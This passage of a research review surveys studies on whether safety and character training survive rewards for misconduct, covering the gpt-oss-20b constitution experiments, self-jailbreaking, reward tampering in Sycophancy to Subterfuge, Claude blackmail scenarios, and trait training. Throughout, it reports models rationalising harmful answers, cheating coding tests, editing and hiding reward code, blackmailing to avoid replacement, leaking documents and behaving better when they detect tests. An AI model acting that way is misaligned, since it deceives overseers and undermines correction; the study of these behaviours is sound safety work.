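A stronger test teaches a model good values and then rewards it for violating them. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) did this in *It's Just a Small Weapon* with gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. They first gave it character training, which teaches a model to hold a consistent set of values, usually set out in a written constitution. This was not adversarial training, because they did not search for jailbreaks that worked.

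The researchers wrote three constitutions, each with five rules. The rules required the model to be honest, refuse to help with serious harm, do a task properly instead of gaming the way it was judged, favour America, and prefer six listed cheeses to six others. The original model had no particular loyalty to America or preference for those six cheeses, so the last two rules showed how much of the character training survived. One constitution gave no reasons for its rules, another said that they applied because the constitution assigned them, and the third derived the other rules from loyalty to America.

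Character training used synthetic documents about the constitution, then examples of answers that followed it, and finally reinforcement learning with a judge that checked the model's answers against the rules. Afterwards, the models almost always chose the listed cheeses and the American companies. They also became harder to trick with harmful requests disguised as mathematics problems, such as finding the "optimal" way to commit a crime under certain constraints. The original model gave seriously harmful answers to 8.1% of these requests, while none of the character-trained models did so for more than 1.4%.

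Khursheed and colleagues then rewarded the models for answering harmful requests in this disguise and penalised them for answering the plain versions. In some runs, they also kept rewarding the models for following the constitution on all the other prompts. The table shows how often the models gave seriously harmful answers to disguised requests that they had not seen in training.

| Model | Before this training | After 60 steps | After 120 steps |
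|---|---|---|---|
| Original gpt-oss-20b | 8% | 82% | 92% |
| Character-trained models | At most 1.4% | 60% | 85–91% |
| Character-trained models, constitution still rewarded | At most 1.4% | 16–32% | 65% |

Character training slowed the change but did not prevent it. Continuing to reward the constitution slowed it much more, but most of the disguised requests still got harmful answers by the end. (When the researchers trained the original model with the constitution reward, it reached 67% after 60 steps, so character training did make a difference.)

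The starting rates may explain much of the delay. Each training step included 256 answers to disguised harmful requests. At the rates measured before training, the original model would give about 21 harmful answers per step, and a character-trained model fewer than four. Training therefore had fewer harmful answers to reinforce in the character-trained models at first, which is how a safety buffer would work, but a few were enough for the behaviour to grow. Each model also wrote more than 61,000 responses over 60 steps, compared with 3,000 in the user-feedback experiment, so some of the small models that resisted giving bad advice in that experiment might have started giving it with longer training.

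In another run, Khursheed and colleagues found that even a model that showed no misbehavior in tests before training could learn to misbehave. They used a different disguise, in which the user claims to be one of the people grading the model. The original gpt-oss-20b gave no harmful answers to 313 test requests with this claim. After 150 steps of training, it answered 96% of them harmfully, compared with under 1% of the same requests without the claim. The reward gave partial credit for partial answers, and the training included borderline requests as well as clearly harmful ones, so the model probably reached the harmful answers gradually.

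The delay did not depend on the rule against harm. When the researchers removed that rule from a constitution and repeated the character training, the model still gave harmful answers to fewer than 1% of disguised requests before the opposing training. After 60 steps of that training, the rate was 59%, compared with 55–64% for the models that had learned the rule. The effect of rules about honesty and gaming evaluations may have transferred to harmful requests. The delay may also be a general effect of more training on well-behaved answers, since the constitution still required many other kinds of good conduct.

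### Reasons for making an exception

The character-trained models often generated reasons why the rules did not apply. After 120 steps, such reasoning came before 92% of their harmful answers, compared with 34% for the original model. One model's reasoning justified helping because a shiv is "just a small weapon". Another's treated using stolen credit cards as acceptable under its rule against serious harm because the crime was not lethal.

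These models still remembered their rules. About 86% of their harmful answers followed reasoning in which they called the request harmful or asked themselves whether to answer, compared with about 24% for the original model. The character-trained models had learned from the reward to interpret their rules narrowly. This is discouraging for any version of the transfer argument that assumes a model will act well once it knows and endorses a good rule. It is somewhat better news for monitoring, because a developer could see the excuses developing in the reasoning.

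When the researchers put the models' full constitutions in the prompt, the rate of harmful answers fell in all 12 runs they tested, but most of the effect of the opposing training remained. The reasons given in the constitutions made little difference. Models with each of the three constitutions learned to answer the disguised requests and made similar excuses.

### Coding tasks after character training

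Khursheed and colleagues also trained the original model and two of the character-trained ones on coding tasks that the models could pass by cheating. This is closer to the coding agent's situation, since no user asks for anything harmful. They measured cheating with tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so a program can pass only by cheating. The prompt explicitly told the model to stop and report the contradiction.

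On one set of these tasks, the original model's hack rate rose from 3% to 38%. The rate for the model whose constitution simply assigned the rules rose from 0.5% to 52%. The model with the loyalty-based constitution reached only 13%, but results varied too much between repeated runs for the researchers to attribute the difference to the constitution. On a second set, made from repairs to real software projects, the character-trained models hacked about as often as the original even before being rewarded for it. The rule they had learned against gaming evaluations apparently did not carry over to this kind of work.

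The format of the examples may be part of the reason. In some runs, the researchers mixed questions about the constitution, including ones about gaming a metric, into the coding training. The models' answers to these questions made up about a quarter of what they wrote at each step, and a judge rewarded answers that followed the rules. This did not reduce hacking on the coding tasks. But on short written tasks that state an easily gamed scoring rule, the models gamed about 25%, compared with 37% when the researchers mixed in ordinary chat instead. Rewarding good conduct in conversation improved behavior only in that format, which fits the earlier evidence that the effects of training depend on the form of the examples.

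Character training also made some of the remaining cheating harder to catch. Three AI monitors read transcripts of the software repairs, and all of them caught a smaller share of the character-trained models' hacks than of the original model's, mainly because the character-trained models hacked on different tasks, where cheating was harder to spot. On the 70 tasks that every model hacked, the monitors did about equally well on each model's transcripts.

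### What survived the opposing rewards

Some effects of character training lasted, mostly in behaviour that the new rewards did not target. After the coding training, the character-trained models still gamed the short written tasks about half as often as the original model. One of these tasks is to write a guide to smartphone battery problems, with instructions saying that a guide with more solutions will score higher. Before the coding training, the original model presented 66 fixes as separate, but listed "Turn off battery-heavy widgets" as both number 37 and number 40. The loyalty-based model listed 20 distinct steps, even after the coding training had rewarded hacking.

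In one case, training on disguised harmful requests also made the original model lie more often on a test that pressures it to contradict facts it knows, but barely raised the character-trained models' rate. The preference for the listed cheeses mostly survived both kinds of opposing training, but loyalty to America often weakened, even in runs that rewarded nothing contrary to it. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that good behaviour may have persisted in other studies, including one on anti-scheming training, because later training did not reward the opposite.

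Character training made the models better at refusing disguised requests, but it did not improve their own choices in tests of agentic misalignment, where they had tools. The model with assigned rules took harmful actions in 9.6% of staged scenarios, compared with 2.4% for the original model. The model with unexplained rules did so in 6.5%, also a significant increase. The loyalty-based model's rate of 3.7% was not clearly different from the original's.

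Rewarding harmful answers then made every model take harmful actions more often. Control models trained on harmless requests instead of the disguised harmful ones did so 6 to 11 percentage points less often, so the harmful requests seem to have caused the increase. This suggests that complying with misuse and behaving badly as an agent are connected. However, before this training none of the models had blackmailed anyone, and almost all of their harmful actions were leaks of confidential documents that an outsider had asked for. If the later increase also consisted mainly of leaks, the models may simply have become more willing to do what people asked.

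These results come from one model with 20 billion parameters, with only one character training run per constitution. The rewards were also deliberately artificial, because every coding environment in the opposing training was hackable, whereas a developer would normally try to remove the loopholes. The results are good evidence that a strong, consistent reward can overcome character training, but they don't show how much character training would help against occasional faulty rewards.

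### Refusals that weaken without a bad reward

The effects of safety training can also weaken when later training contains nothing harmful. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) examined nine open models given extra training in reasoning, mostly on mathematics, science or programming. Before this training, models of the same families gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of 313 plainly harmful requests. Afterwards, the rates ranged from 60% to 95%, without any attempt to trick the models. The scoring counted even a mostly unhelpful answer as harmful if it contained one useful detail, but the same strict standard applied before and after.

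In many cases, the models reasoned their way into answering harmful requests that contained no jailbreak. When asked for a plan to steal customers' credit card details from a shop, one model supposed that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences. Others decided that a request was hypothetical, educational or meant for a story. Yong and Bach found such reasoning behind 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model. One series of models began reasoning this way after training on only 1,000 examples, none of which contained phrases typical of such reasoning.

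When asked to classify the requests, the models still labelled 95% to 99% of them as unsafe. To test whether the excuses mattered, the researchers stopped one model whenever it wrote an excuse and had it rewrite the sentence until it no longer made one. The excuses shifted the model's internal activity towards compliance and away from treating the request as harmful, while the replacement sentences had almost no effect on either.

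Most of these models had learned by imitating written reasoning, so an on-policy safety buffer would not have protected them. But a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that received only reinforcement learning also became much less safe. This result is a reason to be cautious about relying on the buffer, though it provides little evidence about what happens when a reward directly favours misconduct.

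Yong and Bach repeated the reasoning training for one model with 50 safety examples added, and harmful answers to plain requests fell from 80.2% to 4.9%, with no loss of reasoning ability. The examples contained no jailbreaks, but the success rate of attacks that supplied the start of the model's answer also fell, from 92.1% to 14.6%. The model still made excuses in about 37% of its safe responses, but then refused anyway. A small amount of safety data can evidently preserve refusals through ordinary training, but this experiment did not test whether it also preserves honesty or good conduct with tools.

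### Training away mild gaming

A developer who finds that rewards have taught a model to misbehave will probably correct the failures that are easiest to find. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a 2024 Anthropic study led by Carson Denison, tested whether correcting those failures also removes more serious misconduct. Hubinger, who worked on the study, described the results on the podcast AXRP.

The researchers gave a model from the Claude 2 generation increasingly serious opportunities to game its reward. At first it could earn reward by telling users what they wanted to hear. Later it could tick off every task on a checklist without doing the work. In the final test, it could edit the code that calculated its reward and hide the change. At each stage, the researchers checked whether training on milder kinds of gaming had led to more serious kinds that they had not yet rewarded.

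The misbehavior spread to a limited extent. Hubinger and Filan recalled that false entries on the checklist rose from zero to more than 40% after training on sycophancy. The model edited its reward and hid the evidence in only five of 10,000 trials, compared with none in about 100,000 for a model that had not been through the earlier stages. Ordinary safety training did not prevent the spread, since the model was also rewarded throughout for being helpful, honest and harmless.

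The researchers then trained the model to behave properly in some of the earlier settings. Filan recalled that this cut some of the other gaming by about half, and Hubinger agreed that this was about right. It did not eliminate the behaviour. In the reward-editing test, a fall from five cases in 10,000 to two or three would be too small to distinguish from chance without many more attempts.

The final test was also rather odd, because the model had to report how many training steps had taken place but none of its files contained the answer. Hubinger said the team kept the setup simple because Claude 2 was not very good at working with files, and that an impossible task encouraged the model to look around. The model tried to edit the reward about 30 times but usually got some detail wrong, so a more capable model might have succeeded more often. In some of the five successful cases it reasoned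 openly about getting the highest reward, while in others it invented an innocent reason for changing the code.

Hubinger found these results somewhat encouraging, because the misconduct spread less than he had expected and the correction helped. They are less encouraging about whether misuse training reduces deception. Flattery, false checklists and edited reward code are all ways of gaming a reward, yet correcting the milder ones cut some of the others by only about half. Refusing to help build a bomb has much less in common with any of them, so it would be surprising if refusal training alone did better.

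## Misuse training tested on the model's own choices

Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in up to 96% of trials of the shutdown scenario, although Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful requests. *Teaching Claude Why* describes their search for training that would also improve a model's own choices.

### A gap in Claude 4's training

Kutasov and colleagues mostly blame the lack of tool use in the safety training. Training on chat had been enough when people used the models mainly for chat, but in the blackmail scenario the model reads and sends a company's email on its own. They think the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and reverted to acting like the AI characters in its pretraining data.

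If so, a model should behave worse when it has less reason to think the AI in the scenario is Claude. The researchers tested this with a scenario about sabotaging cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the prompt gave the AI a different, randomly chosen name, though it still misbehaved fairly often when the AI was named Claude.

They also tried changing what the model expected of AI characters. They further trained a pretrained model on about 14 million tokens of fictional stories in which an AI acts in line with Claude's constitution. The stories were not written around blackmail or the other test scenarios. After the same light chat training, this model took the harmful option significantly less often than a copy not trained on the stories.

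Another result gives a rough idea of how far ordinary safety training carries over. Kutasov and colleagues ran a reduced version of Anthropic's post-training, concentrated on alignment data, on a smaller model. Agentic misalignment fell slightly, then levelled off early in the run. So there was some transfer to the model's own conduct, but more training of the same kind added little. (The alignment data was probably not all harmful requests, so even this small effect may not belong entirely to misuse training.)

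The same result is evidence against the idea that the safety training itself encouraged blackmail, since the rate should then have risen. There is less evidence on whether other training, such as rewards for coding, contributed. These experiments used reinforcement learning only on practice tasks aimed at harmlessness, so they could not test the effect of coding rewards. However, models with only pretraining and some supervised fine-tuning already blackmailed in more than 60% of trials, so faulty coding rewards were not necessary for a model to learn blackmail, though they may have made the problem worse.

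### Harmful requests with unused tools

If the gap was responsible, safety training should help more when it looks less like plain chat. To test this, Kutasov and colleagues started with the pretrained model underlying Claude Sonnet 4, after some initial fine-tuning, and used reinforcement learning to train copies of it on different mixtures of tasks.

In the simplest mixture, most tasks consisted of a harmful request or jailbreak attempt, with brief background instructions or none. For other mixtures, the researchers kept the user's messages from some of these tasks unchanged, but added descriptions of tools the model could call and wrote longer, more varied background instructions. In some of these instructions, they tried to describe a situation in which helping with the harmful request would be acceptable.

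In the simple version, a user might ask how to get into somebody else's bank account, with little else in the prompt. In the augmented version, the same message might follow a page of instructions about a fraud-prevention company and descriptions of tools for searching files and sending email. The model does not need the tools, and it should still refuse. Both versions have a human user, and the model never has to carry out a task by itself.

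The researchers then tracked each copy's average score on three honeypot evaluations: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Scores improved faster when the mixture included augmented tasks. The users' harmful requests had not changed, so the added material must have caused the faster improvement.

The size of the effect is less clear. Kutasov and colleagues write in their introduction that this training "substantially reduced agentic misalignment", but in their results they describe "a small but significant improvement" in how quickly the model got better. The second description is safer to rely on because it concerns what they measured. A model that improves faster also may not be better at the end of training, since a slower copy might catch up.

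Every copy received misuse training, so measuring its contribution would take several more copies of the model.

| User's message | Added to the task | Trained in this experiment? | What the copy would help to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly harmful | Little or nothing | Yes | Starting point for comparison |
| Mostly harmful | Tools and varied instructions, in some tasks | Yes | Effect of the additions |
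| Harmless | Tools and varied instructions | No | Whether the additions work without misuse |
| Mostly harmful | Tools only | No | Effect of the tools |
| Mostly harmful | Varied instructions only | No | Effect of the instructions |
| Harmless | Little or nothing | No | Effect of the harmful requests |

The most important missing comparison is a copy of the model trained on harmless messages with added tools. Honeypot evaluations also combine long background instructions with tools, so training on that format might help even if every user request were harmless. If that copy improved just as fast, the harmful requests would have contributed nothing to the gain.

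The added instructions also make the results harder to interpret. Some included justifications for harmful help, which made the misuse prompts harder and in effect turned some plain requests into jailbreaks. The model may have learned to keep to its values when instructions push against them, which would be the transfer that optimists hope for. Or it may have learned to respond cautiously to contrived instructions, which are common in honeypots. It would then do better on staged tests without becoming more honest in ordinary work. Kutasov and colleagues do not report attack success rates or needless refusal rates for these copies, either of which would help show what the training changed.

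### Examples with and without reasons

Before settling on broader methods, the researchers tried training directly on situations like those in the tests. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as sabotaging a competing AI. They sampled responses, kept about 10,000 in which the model did not take the unethical option, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on them.

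This reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%, a surprisingly small drop given that the examples closely resembled the tests and every one showed the right choice. Selecting responses with the model that Anthropic used to score answers in reinforcement learning was even less effective, probably because that model evaluated such situations poorly.

The researchers next changed the responses but kept the same kind of scenario. When generating the new responses, they added an instruction to think carefully about the role of AI, act openly and oppose deception, then removed it before training. In these responses, the model made the same choices but gave more attention to why sabotage or deception would be wrong. The table gives the results for copies of Claude Sonnet 4, averaged over the three honeypot evaluations.

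| Additional training | Amount of text | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Honeypots in which the model behaves well | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Honeypots with ethical reasoning | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More honeypots with ethical reasoning | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The last row is the most interesting because in those examples the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. In one, a security architect for a power grid asks whether to let automated defences cut off more of the network without human approval. An earlier automatic response blacked out 47,000 customers, but attackers are now exploiting the time staff take to decide. Claude declines to choose a threshold, explains why the decision belongs to the people responsible for the grid, and suggests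 ways to speed up approval without giving the software more authority.

Training on these conversations, which contain no blackmail and no tools for the model to use, matched the best result from honeypot training with about one twenty-eighth of the text. Kutasov and colleagues give the resulting rate of misconduct as zero in their introduction. The training also changed the model's reasoning in the blackmail scenario. Models that blackmail often call it an ethical grey area and then argue that their goal justifies it. The retrained model instead listed five options, including blackmail, and concluded that the company had a right to replace it.

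Much of the benefit came from the last step in preparing the data, in which a fresh copy of Claude read each conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the advice to fit it better. Without this step, the misconduct rate was 19%, hardly better than with no additional training. When only an earlier step was left out, in which Claude improved the users' questions, the rate was 2%, and the increase over the full process was within the margin of error.

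This supports the view that training in chat can change what a model does with tools, but it is weaker support for misuse training. The users in these examples are not necessarily trying to cause harm, and the responses rarely teach a simple refusal. A model can decline to help build a bomb in one sentence, without any of the reasoning that seems to have made the advice effective.

But stating reasons may not be the whole explanation. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) tried a much simpler version of the idea. They trained a small Qwen model on mathematics answers that end with the result in a box, then asked it questions about other subjects. It boxed 10.3% of its answers. When each training answer began with a first-person statement that the model always puts its final answer in a box, the rate rose to 94.5%. A neutral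 sentence that didn't mention boxes still raised the rate to 62.5%, and they have no explanation for this.

They also trained models to value their own continued operation. The version with the most explicit arguments for this resisted shutdown most strongly in new scenarios. Giving reasons seems to help a trait spread to new situations whether or not the trait is good, so the quality of the reasons matters too.

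### Teaching the constitution

The results with the advice data suggested that a model might do even better if it learned the whole constitution. Kutasov and colleagues generated documents about the constitution, including blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts, and trained models on them as if they were ordinary pretraining text. Training on these documents and positive fictional stories reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. Larger collections helped more, up to the largest they tried, about 350 million tokens.

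Kutasov and colleagues also turned the documents into conversations in which a user asks about Claude's values and Claude answers. Models learned the facts of the constitution better from the documents than from the conversations. They suggest that pretraining has taught models to absorb knowledge from documents, whereas a chat example might teach the assistant to make up answers about itself.

The models that remembered the constitution best also tended to blackmail least, which suggests that they had learned more than how to recite it. But even Claude Opus 4.5 described its beliefs somewhat differently when asked what "Claude" thinks than when asked what "you" think.

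The researchers added about 12,000 stories about ordinary difficult conversations, in which the AI sets healthy boundaries, handles self-criticism and stays calm. The stories also narrate the AI's thinking. Misconduct fell by a further factor of 1.3 to 3, depending on the measure. The researchers are unsure whether the psychological themes mattered or whether any stories about a kind, ethical AI would have worked as well.

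Four versions of a smaller model went through reinforcement learning to test whether these gains last. One had received only general fine-tuning. The other three had also trained on constitutional documents, and two of those had additional examples of good conduct or answers about values. The versions that behaved better at the start stayed ahead throughout. However, the reinforcement learning targeted harmlessness, so it rewarded much the same behaviour as the earlier training. The experiment therefore does not show that the gains would survive months of rewards for passing software tests.

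de la Fuente and Conmy found that even harmless training can undo such gains. They took a Qwen model that had learned to behave better in agentic misalignment scenarios through supervised fine-tuning, and trained it on general questions that the model itself had answered. At its worst point, it had lost 88% of the improvement. A version that had first learned from documents, a method called model spec midtraining, lost 39%. They ran this comparison only once, but the difference is large and supports teaching the principles before the examples.

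### Why staged tests overstated the improvement

Training on honeypots made models behave better in similar honeypots but did not improve their results on a broader automated audit they had not been trained for. The copy that learned from advice did best on the audit's overall measure of misaligned behaviour, though it trained on far less text.

Kutasov and colleagues think honeypot training reduced the bad behaviour without fixing its underlying cause. The generated honeypot scenarios all have a similar structure, with a strong goal, an obstacle and a wrongful way around it. A model can do well on them by learning to recognise this structure and decline the shortcut. That doesn't help when the situation doesn't look like a temptation, such as an unclear instruction or a programming task with weak tests. The advice examples cover a wide range of principles and settings, and their answers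 explain how to decide, so a model could not reproduce them by learning a narrow rule about one kind of story.

Honeypot training also makes the honeypots less useful for finding out whether something is wrong with the model. A low rate of blackmail is some evidence of good character before the training, but afterwards it may only show that the model has learned the test.

Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 were the only released models that Anthropic trained on these generated honeypots. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was close to zero, but in situations far from the training examples it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models. Those later models differed from Sonnet 4.5 in many ways, so the comparison can't show that the honeypot training caused the difference, but it agrees with the controlled experiments.

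Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be in a test, adds to the problem. In the original blackmail study, Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, the model misbehaved less when it stated that it was in a test and more when it stated that the situation was real. Sonnet 4.5 was much better than earlier models at recognising tests, and Pan argued in 2025 that this seemed to account for a meaningful part of its apparent improvement. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reported that suppressing this recognition sometimes increased misbehaviour, although the model remained at least as well behaved as earlier Claude models.

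Kutasov and colleagues write that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has achieved a perfect score on the agentic misalignment evaluation, meaning that none resorted to blackmail. In Haiku 4.5's system card, Anthropic declined to publish full results from an expanded set of such scenarios because the model had often remarked that it seemed to be in a test. The company did not trust its behaviour there to represent what it would do in a real emergency. Haiku 4.5 had also trained on similar scenarios, so its perfect score is weak evidence. Later models had not trained on them, so their scores deserve more weight.

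The models in the controlled experiments, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, had at least not been pretrained on descriptions of the tests, because both finished pretraining before Anthropic published the blackmail study. This removes only part of the problem, since they could still have detected that a scenario looked artificial.

Anthropic later explored a wider range of simulated workplaces than the original scenarios covered, and found agents altering records, hiding a code change, mislabelling a transcript and coaching a person who was acting on their behalf. These failures are more like the coding agent's false report than blackmail is, and a developer who measured only blackmail rates would have missed them.

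### Tests outside Anthropic

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with unused tools. The closest outside work is *SIGMA* (Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apple and Johns Hopkins University. In it, the open model Qwen3.6-27B wrote its own training dilemmas from a constitution and judged its own answers. Each dilemma had two versions that differed in one important fact, such as whether somebody had authorised an action, so the model could not succeed by refusing everything that looked dangerous.

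The training used only single chat exchanges, but the model behaved far better when using tools. This confirms the result from the advice data on a model from another developer. The experiment isn't a clean test of misuse training, because the dilemmas covered three kinds of threat: malicious users, malicious instructions in documents or web pages, and a model tempted to serve its own ends, which is the same sort of misconduct the tests covered.

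For a comparison closer to ordinary misuse training, they fine-tuned another copy of the model on *STAR-1* (2025), a published collection of curated safety examples, along with some harmless examples to limit needless refusals. They also tried a form of Constitutional AI, in which the model criticises and revises its own answers according to a constitution and then learns from the revisions. In the table of results, lower is better in the first, third and fourth numeric columns.

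| Training | Harmful tool requests carried out | Harmless tool tasks completed | Agentic misalignment | Pursuit of power or self-preservation | Correct answer after user objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 22.6 | 76.6 | 79.1% | 56.6% | 84.2% |
| STAR-1 | 16.3 | 65.3 | 27.2% | 52.6% | 83.6% |
| Constitutional AI | 26.0 | 78.3 | 35.3% | 50.0% | 82.5% |
| SIGMA | 14.8 | 76.7 | 3.8% | 19.7% | 86.3% |

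Training on STAR-1 cut agentic misalignment by about two thirds with fewer than 2,000 examples, a much larger effect than Anthropic saw from its own chat-based safety training. This is the section's strongest apparent evidence that misuse training transfers, but the trained copy also completed fewer harmless tasks with tools, so some of the improvement could come from acting less. STAR-1's examples also included written reasoning from the model DeepSeek-R1, so they taught more than refusal. Sycophancy and the pursuit of power and self-preservation did not clearly change.

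The Constitutional AI copy counts against the idea that models behave better because they learn to resist misuse. It became no better at refusing harmful requests, yet its agentic misalignment fell by more than half. Zhang and colleagues found a similar result when they varied the reward for their own dilemmas. A reward for following the constitution as a whole cut agentic misalignment to 16.0%, but left the score for carrying out harmful requests at 26.7, slightly worse than before training. A reward based on detailed criteria for each dilemma lowered that score to 16.1 but did little to reduce agentic misalignment. The differences in the misuse scores are modest compared with their margins of error. Even so, two copies trained on the same prompts improved in different respects, which would be odd if both kinds of behaviour depended mainly on one trait.

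Much of the benefit also depended on the model reasoning before it acted. When the researchers switched off reasoning in the SIGMA copy, agentic misalignment rose from 3.8% to 38.4%, still less than half the original model's rate without reasoning. They note that models may recognise such evaluations as tests, and they did not measure how much this affected their results.

### Where these methods stop

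Blackmail was a favourable case for training that supplies missing guidance. If Kutasov and colleagues are right, no reward had taught Claude to blackmail anyone, and the model lacked guidance for an unfamiliar situation. Better examples and a clearer idea of its character could provide that guidance.

Reward hacking usually begins differently, because a training task rewards the model for it. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim or believe that their methods would make a model less likely to learn reward hacking from tasks that encourage it. They think developers also need to make rewards consistent with the constitution throughout training, which remains an unsolved problem. In Khursheed and colleagues' coding experiments, a character-trained model still learned to cheat, which suggests this caution is justified.

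## Reinforcing honesty and other good traits

Developers could take a modest step towards rewards that agree with a constitution by mixing tasks that reward good conduct into ordinary reinforcement learning, so that a model is trained to be honest while it learns to code. This might also transfer better than refusal training, because such tasks can train a model to admit its own mistakes under pressure, which a coding agent needs to do.

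In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI trained a model to show fifteen "beneficial traits" and then tested it on dozens of evaluations built independently of the training data.

### Training on fifteen traits

Several of the traits concern honesty and oversight. Truthfulness means making the strongest claim the evidence supports without downplaying uncertainty. Corrigibility means accepting correction or shutdown and not manipulating the people in charge. "Constraint-honest pragmatism" means pursuing the real goal of a task without quietly breaking its rules, which is almost exactly what the special-casing agent failed to do. Other traits, such as making short answers very useful, have little to do with ethics.

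A language model wrote the training conversations, each based on one trait and one of twelve domains, such as health, law or engineering. The researchers steered the model towards hard cases with conflicting interests, misleading framing or uncertain facts, where neither ordinary helpfulness nor a blanket refusal would be enough. Each conversation had its own scoring criteria. In one conversation, a user is writing a blog post about turmeric as a treatment for Crohn's disease and can't find a clinical trial that the assistant cited earlier. The assistant should retract the claim, avoid inventing another citation, and offer only statements the user can check.

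These conversations made up 5% of the reinforcement learning, and OpenAI's standard tasks made up the rest. A baseline model started from the same point and used as much computing power, but trained only on the standard tasks. This is close to the ideal test of transfer, except that it used training in good conduct instead of misuse prompts. The experiment didn't include a model trained with harmful requests as the 5%, so it can't show which kind of training transfers better.

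### Results on outside evaluations

On new conversations that tested seven of the traits, the average score rose from 0.406 for the baseline to 0.607 for the trait-trained model. The trait-trained model also did better on 44 of 53 outside evaluations, which included tests of deception, reward hacking, scheming and harmful advice. Its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After a correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and three declines were statistically significant.

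How far this counts as transfer depends on how much the evaluations differ from the training. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that a test for deception and a conversation that rewards truthfulness may both draw on the same tendency to be honest. They regard this overlap as part of their hypothesis, which is reasonable, but it means that the model had to generalize much less than a model trained only to refuse bomb requests would.

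In a stricter test, the researchers again replaced 5% of the standard tasks, this time using only health conversations that rewarded good conduct, and evaluated the model on other subjects. It beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations, 14 of them significantly, and did significantly worse on one. The average improvement was 11.3 percentage points. The table gives four of the results; higher scores mean better behaviour.

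| Evaluation | Baseline | Trained on health conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding reward hacking on impossible coding tasks | 0.136 | 0.400 |
| Avoiding deception, judged from the model's reasoning | 0.595 | 0.663 |
| Questions about the model's goals and preferences | 0.940 | 0.983 |
| General misalignment | 0.840 | 0.877 |

The last difference could easily be due to chance, but the other three are significant. The coding result is the most striking. Some of these tasks require an impossibly short program or an unachievable running time, so a model can pass only by cheating. Practising good conduct in conversations about health made the model much less likely to cheat, although it still cheated a lot, with a score of 0.400.

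In Khursheed and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, rewarding good answers about a constitution did not reduce hacking on coding tasks. But every coding task in those runs rewarded cheating. OpenAI's standard tasks presumably rewarded it much less often, so the health conversations had less reinforcement of cheating to counteract. If that explains the difference, this kind of training would help most where developers have already removed most loopholes.

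The size of the coding gain is also uncertain. The model trained on all twelve domains improved by a similar amount on the main version of the impossible tasks. But in a separate check, which measured how easily a monitor could spot cheating, the two models cheated at nearly the same rate, 49.7% and 47.3%. The benefit therefore seems to depend on the tasks' setup and scoring.

### The same conversations with a different reward

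Jagadeesh and colleagues tested whether the trait-trained model had improved just because it practised on difficult conversations. They trained another copy on the same conversations from all twelve domains, but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. That copy showed no significant improvement on any of ten outside evaluations, while the model rewarded for good traits improved significantly on seven.

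So the result depended on what the reward favoured, and the content of the conversations was not enough on its own. Zhang and colleagues' experiment with self-written dilemmas also supports this, since different rewards on the same prompts improved different kinds of behaviour. A developer probably can't get the benefits of honesty training by putting a model in situations that call for honesty and rewarding it for something else.

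However, the control's ten evaluations included one test of deception but no test of reward hacking, and the researchers did not run an equivalent control for the health-only model. The rise from 0.136 to 0.400 on coding tasks may therefore be partly due to the health conversations themselves, although the control's results make this less likely.

### How much of the gain was refusal

A model that refuses more requests has fewer chances to deceive. The trait-trained model refused 23.9% of the prompts in the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the baseline. In everyday chat, refusals rose from 1.5% to 2.7%.

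Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore compared the models only on prompts that neither refused. The trait-trained model scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations, by an average of 0.11, and they conclude that refusals do not explain the improvement. But seven of the 20 evaluations measured traits the model had been trained on. The average gain works out at about 0.20 on those seven and only 0.06 on the other thirteen, and the results for deception are weaker still.

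| Evaluation | Refusals, baseline | Refusals, trait-trained | Score when both answered, baseline | Score when both answered, trait-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception, judged from reasoning | 11.5% | 17.7% | 0.613 | 0.610 |
| Deception in tasks with images | 8.3% | 15.9% | 0.617 | 0.629 |
| Anti-scheming | 27.3% | 37.4% | 0.549 | 0.551 |
| Deceptive tool use | 14.5% | 30.6% | 0.050 | 0.122 |
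| Reward hacking on impossible coding tasks | 3.4% | 1.7% | 0.145 | 0.364 |

In the first three rows, the trait-trained model was hardly more honest than the baseline when both answered, so the headline figure of 44 out of 53 makes the reduction in deception look much broader than it was.

But refusal is sometimes the right response. If a test pushes the model to falsify a record and the model declines, it has behaved better, and a comparison that leaves out refusals misses the improvement. The table doesn't distinguish these refusals from excessive caution. The coding result avoids this problem, because the score more than doubled while refusals fell. It is the study's best evidence that the training changed how the model does a task, as well as which tasks it accepts.

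Jagadeesh and colleagues also considered whether the model had merely learned to recognise tests. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations drew on data from real use of OpenAI's products, which looks less like a test. The trait-trained model did better on 14 of them, but by an average of only 3.6 points. The average gain on the other 37 works out at about 11.5 points. Some of the gain may therefore depend on how artificial a test looks, though real conversations may also leave less room for improvement.

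Trait training also did not make misbehaviour harder to catch, unlike output matching, which stopped models from mentioning the cues that had influenced them. The researchers had an AI monitor look for misbehaviour in three evaluations, and multiplied the share of bad cases it caught by the share of good cases it correctly cleared. With trait training, this product rose from 0.740 to 0.907 on the anti-scheming test, and rose slightly on the tests of deceptive tool use and coding.

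### Resistance to harmful prompts

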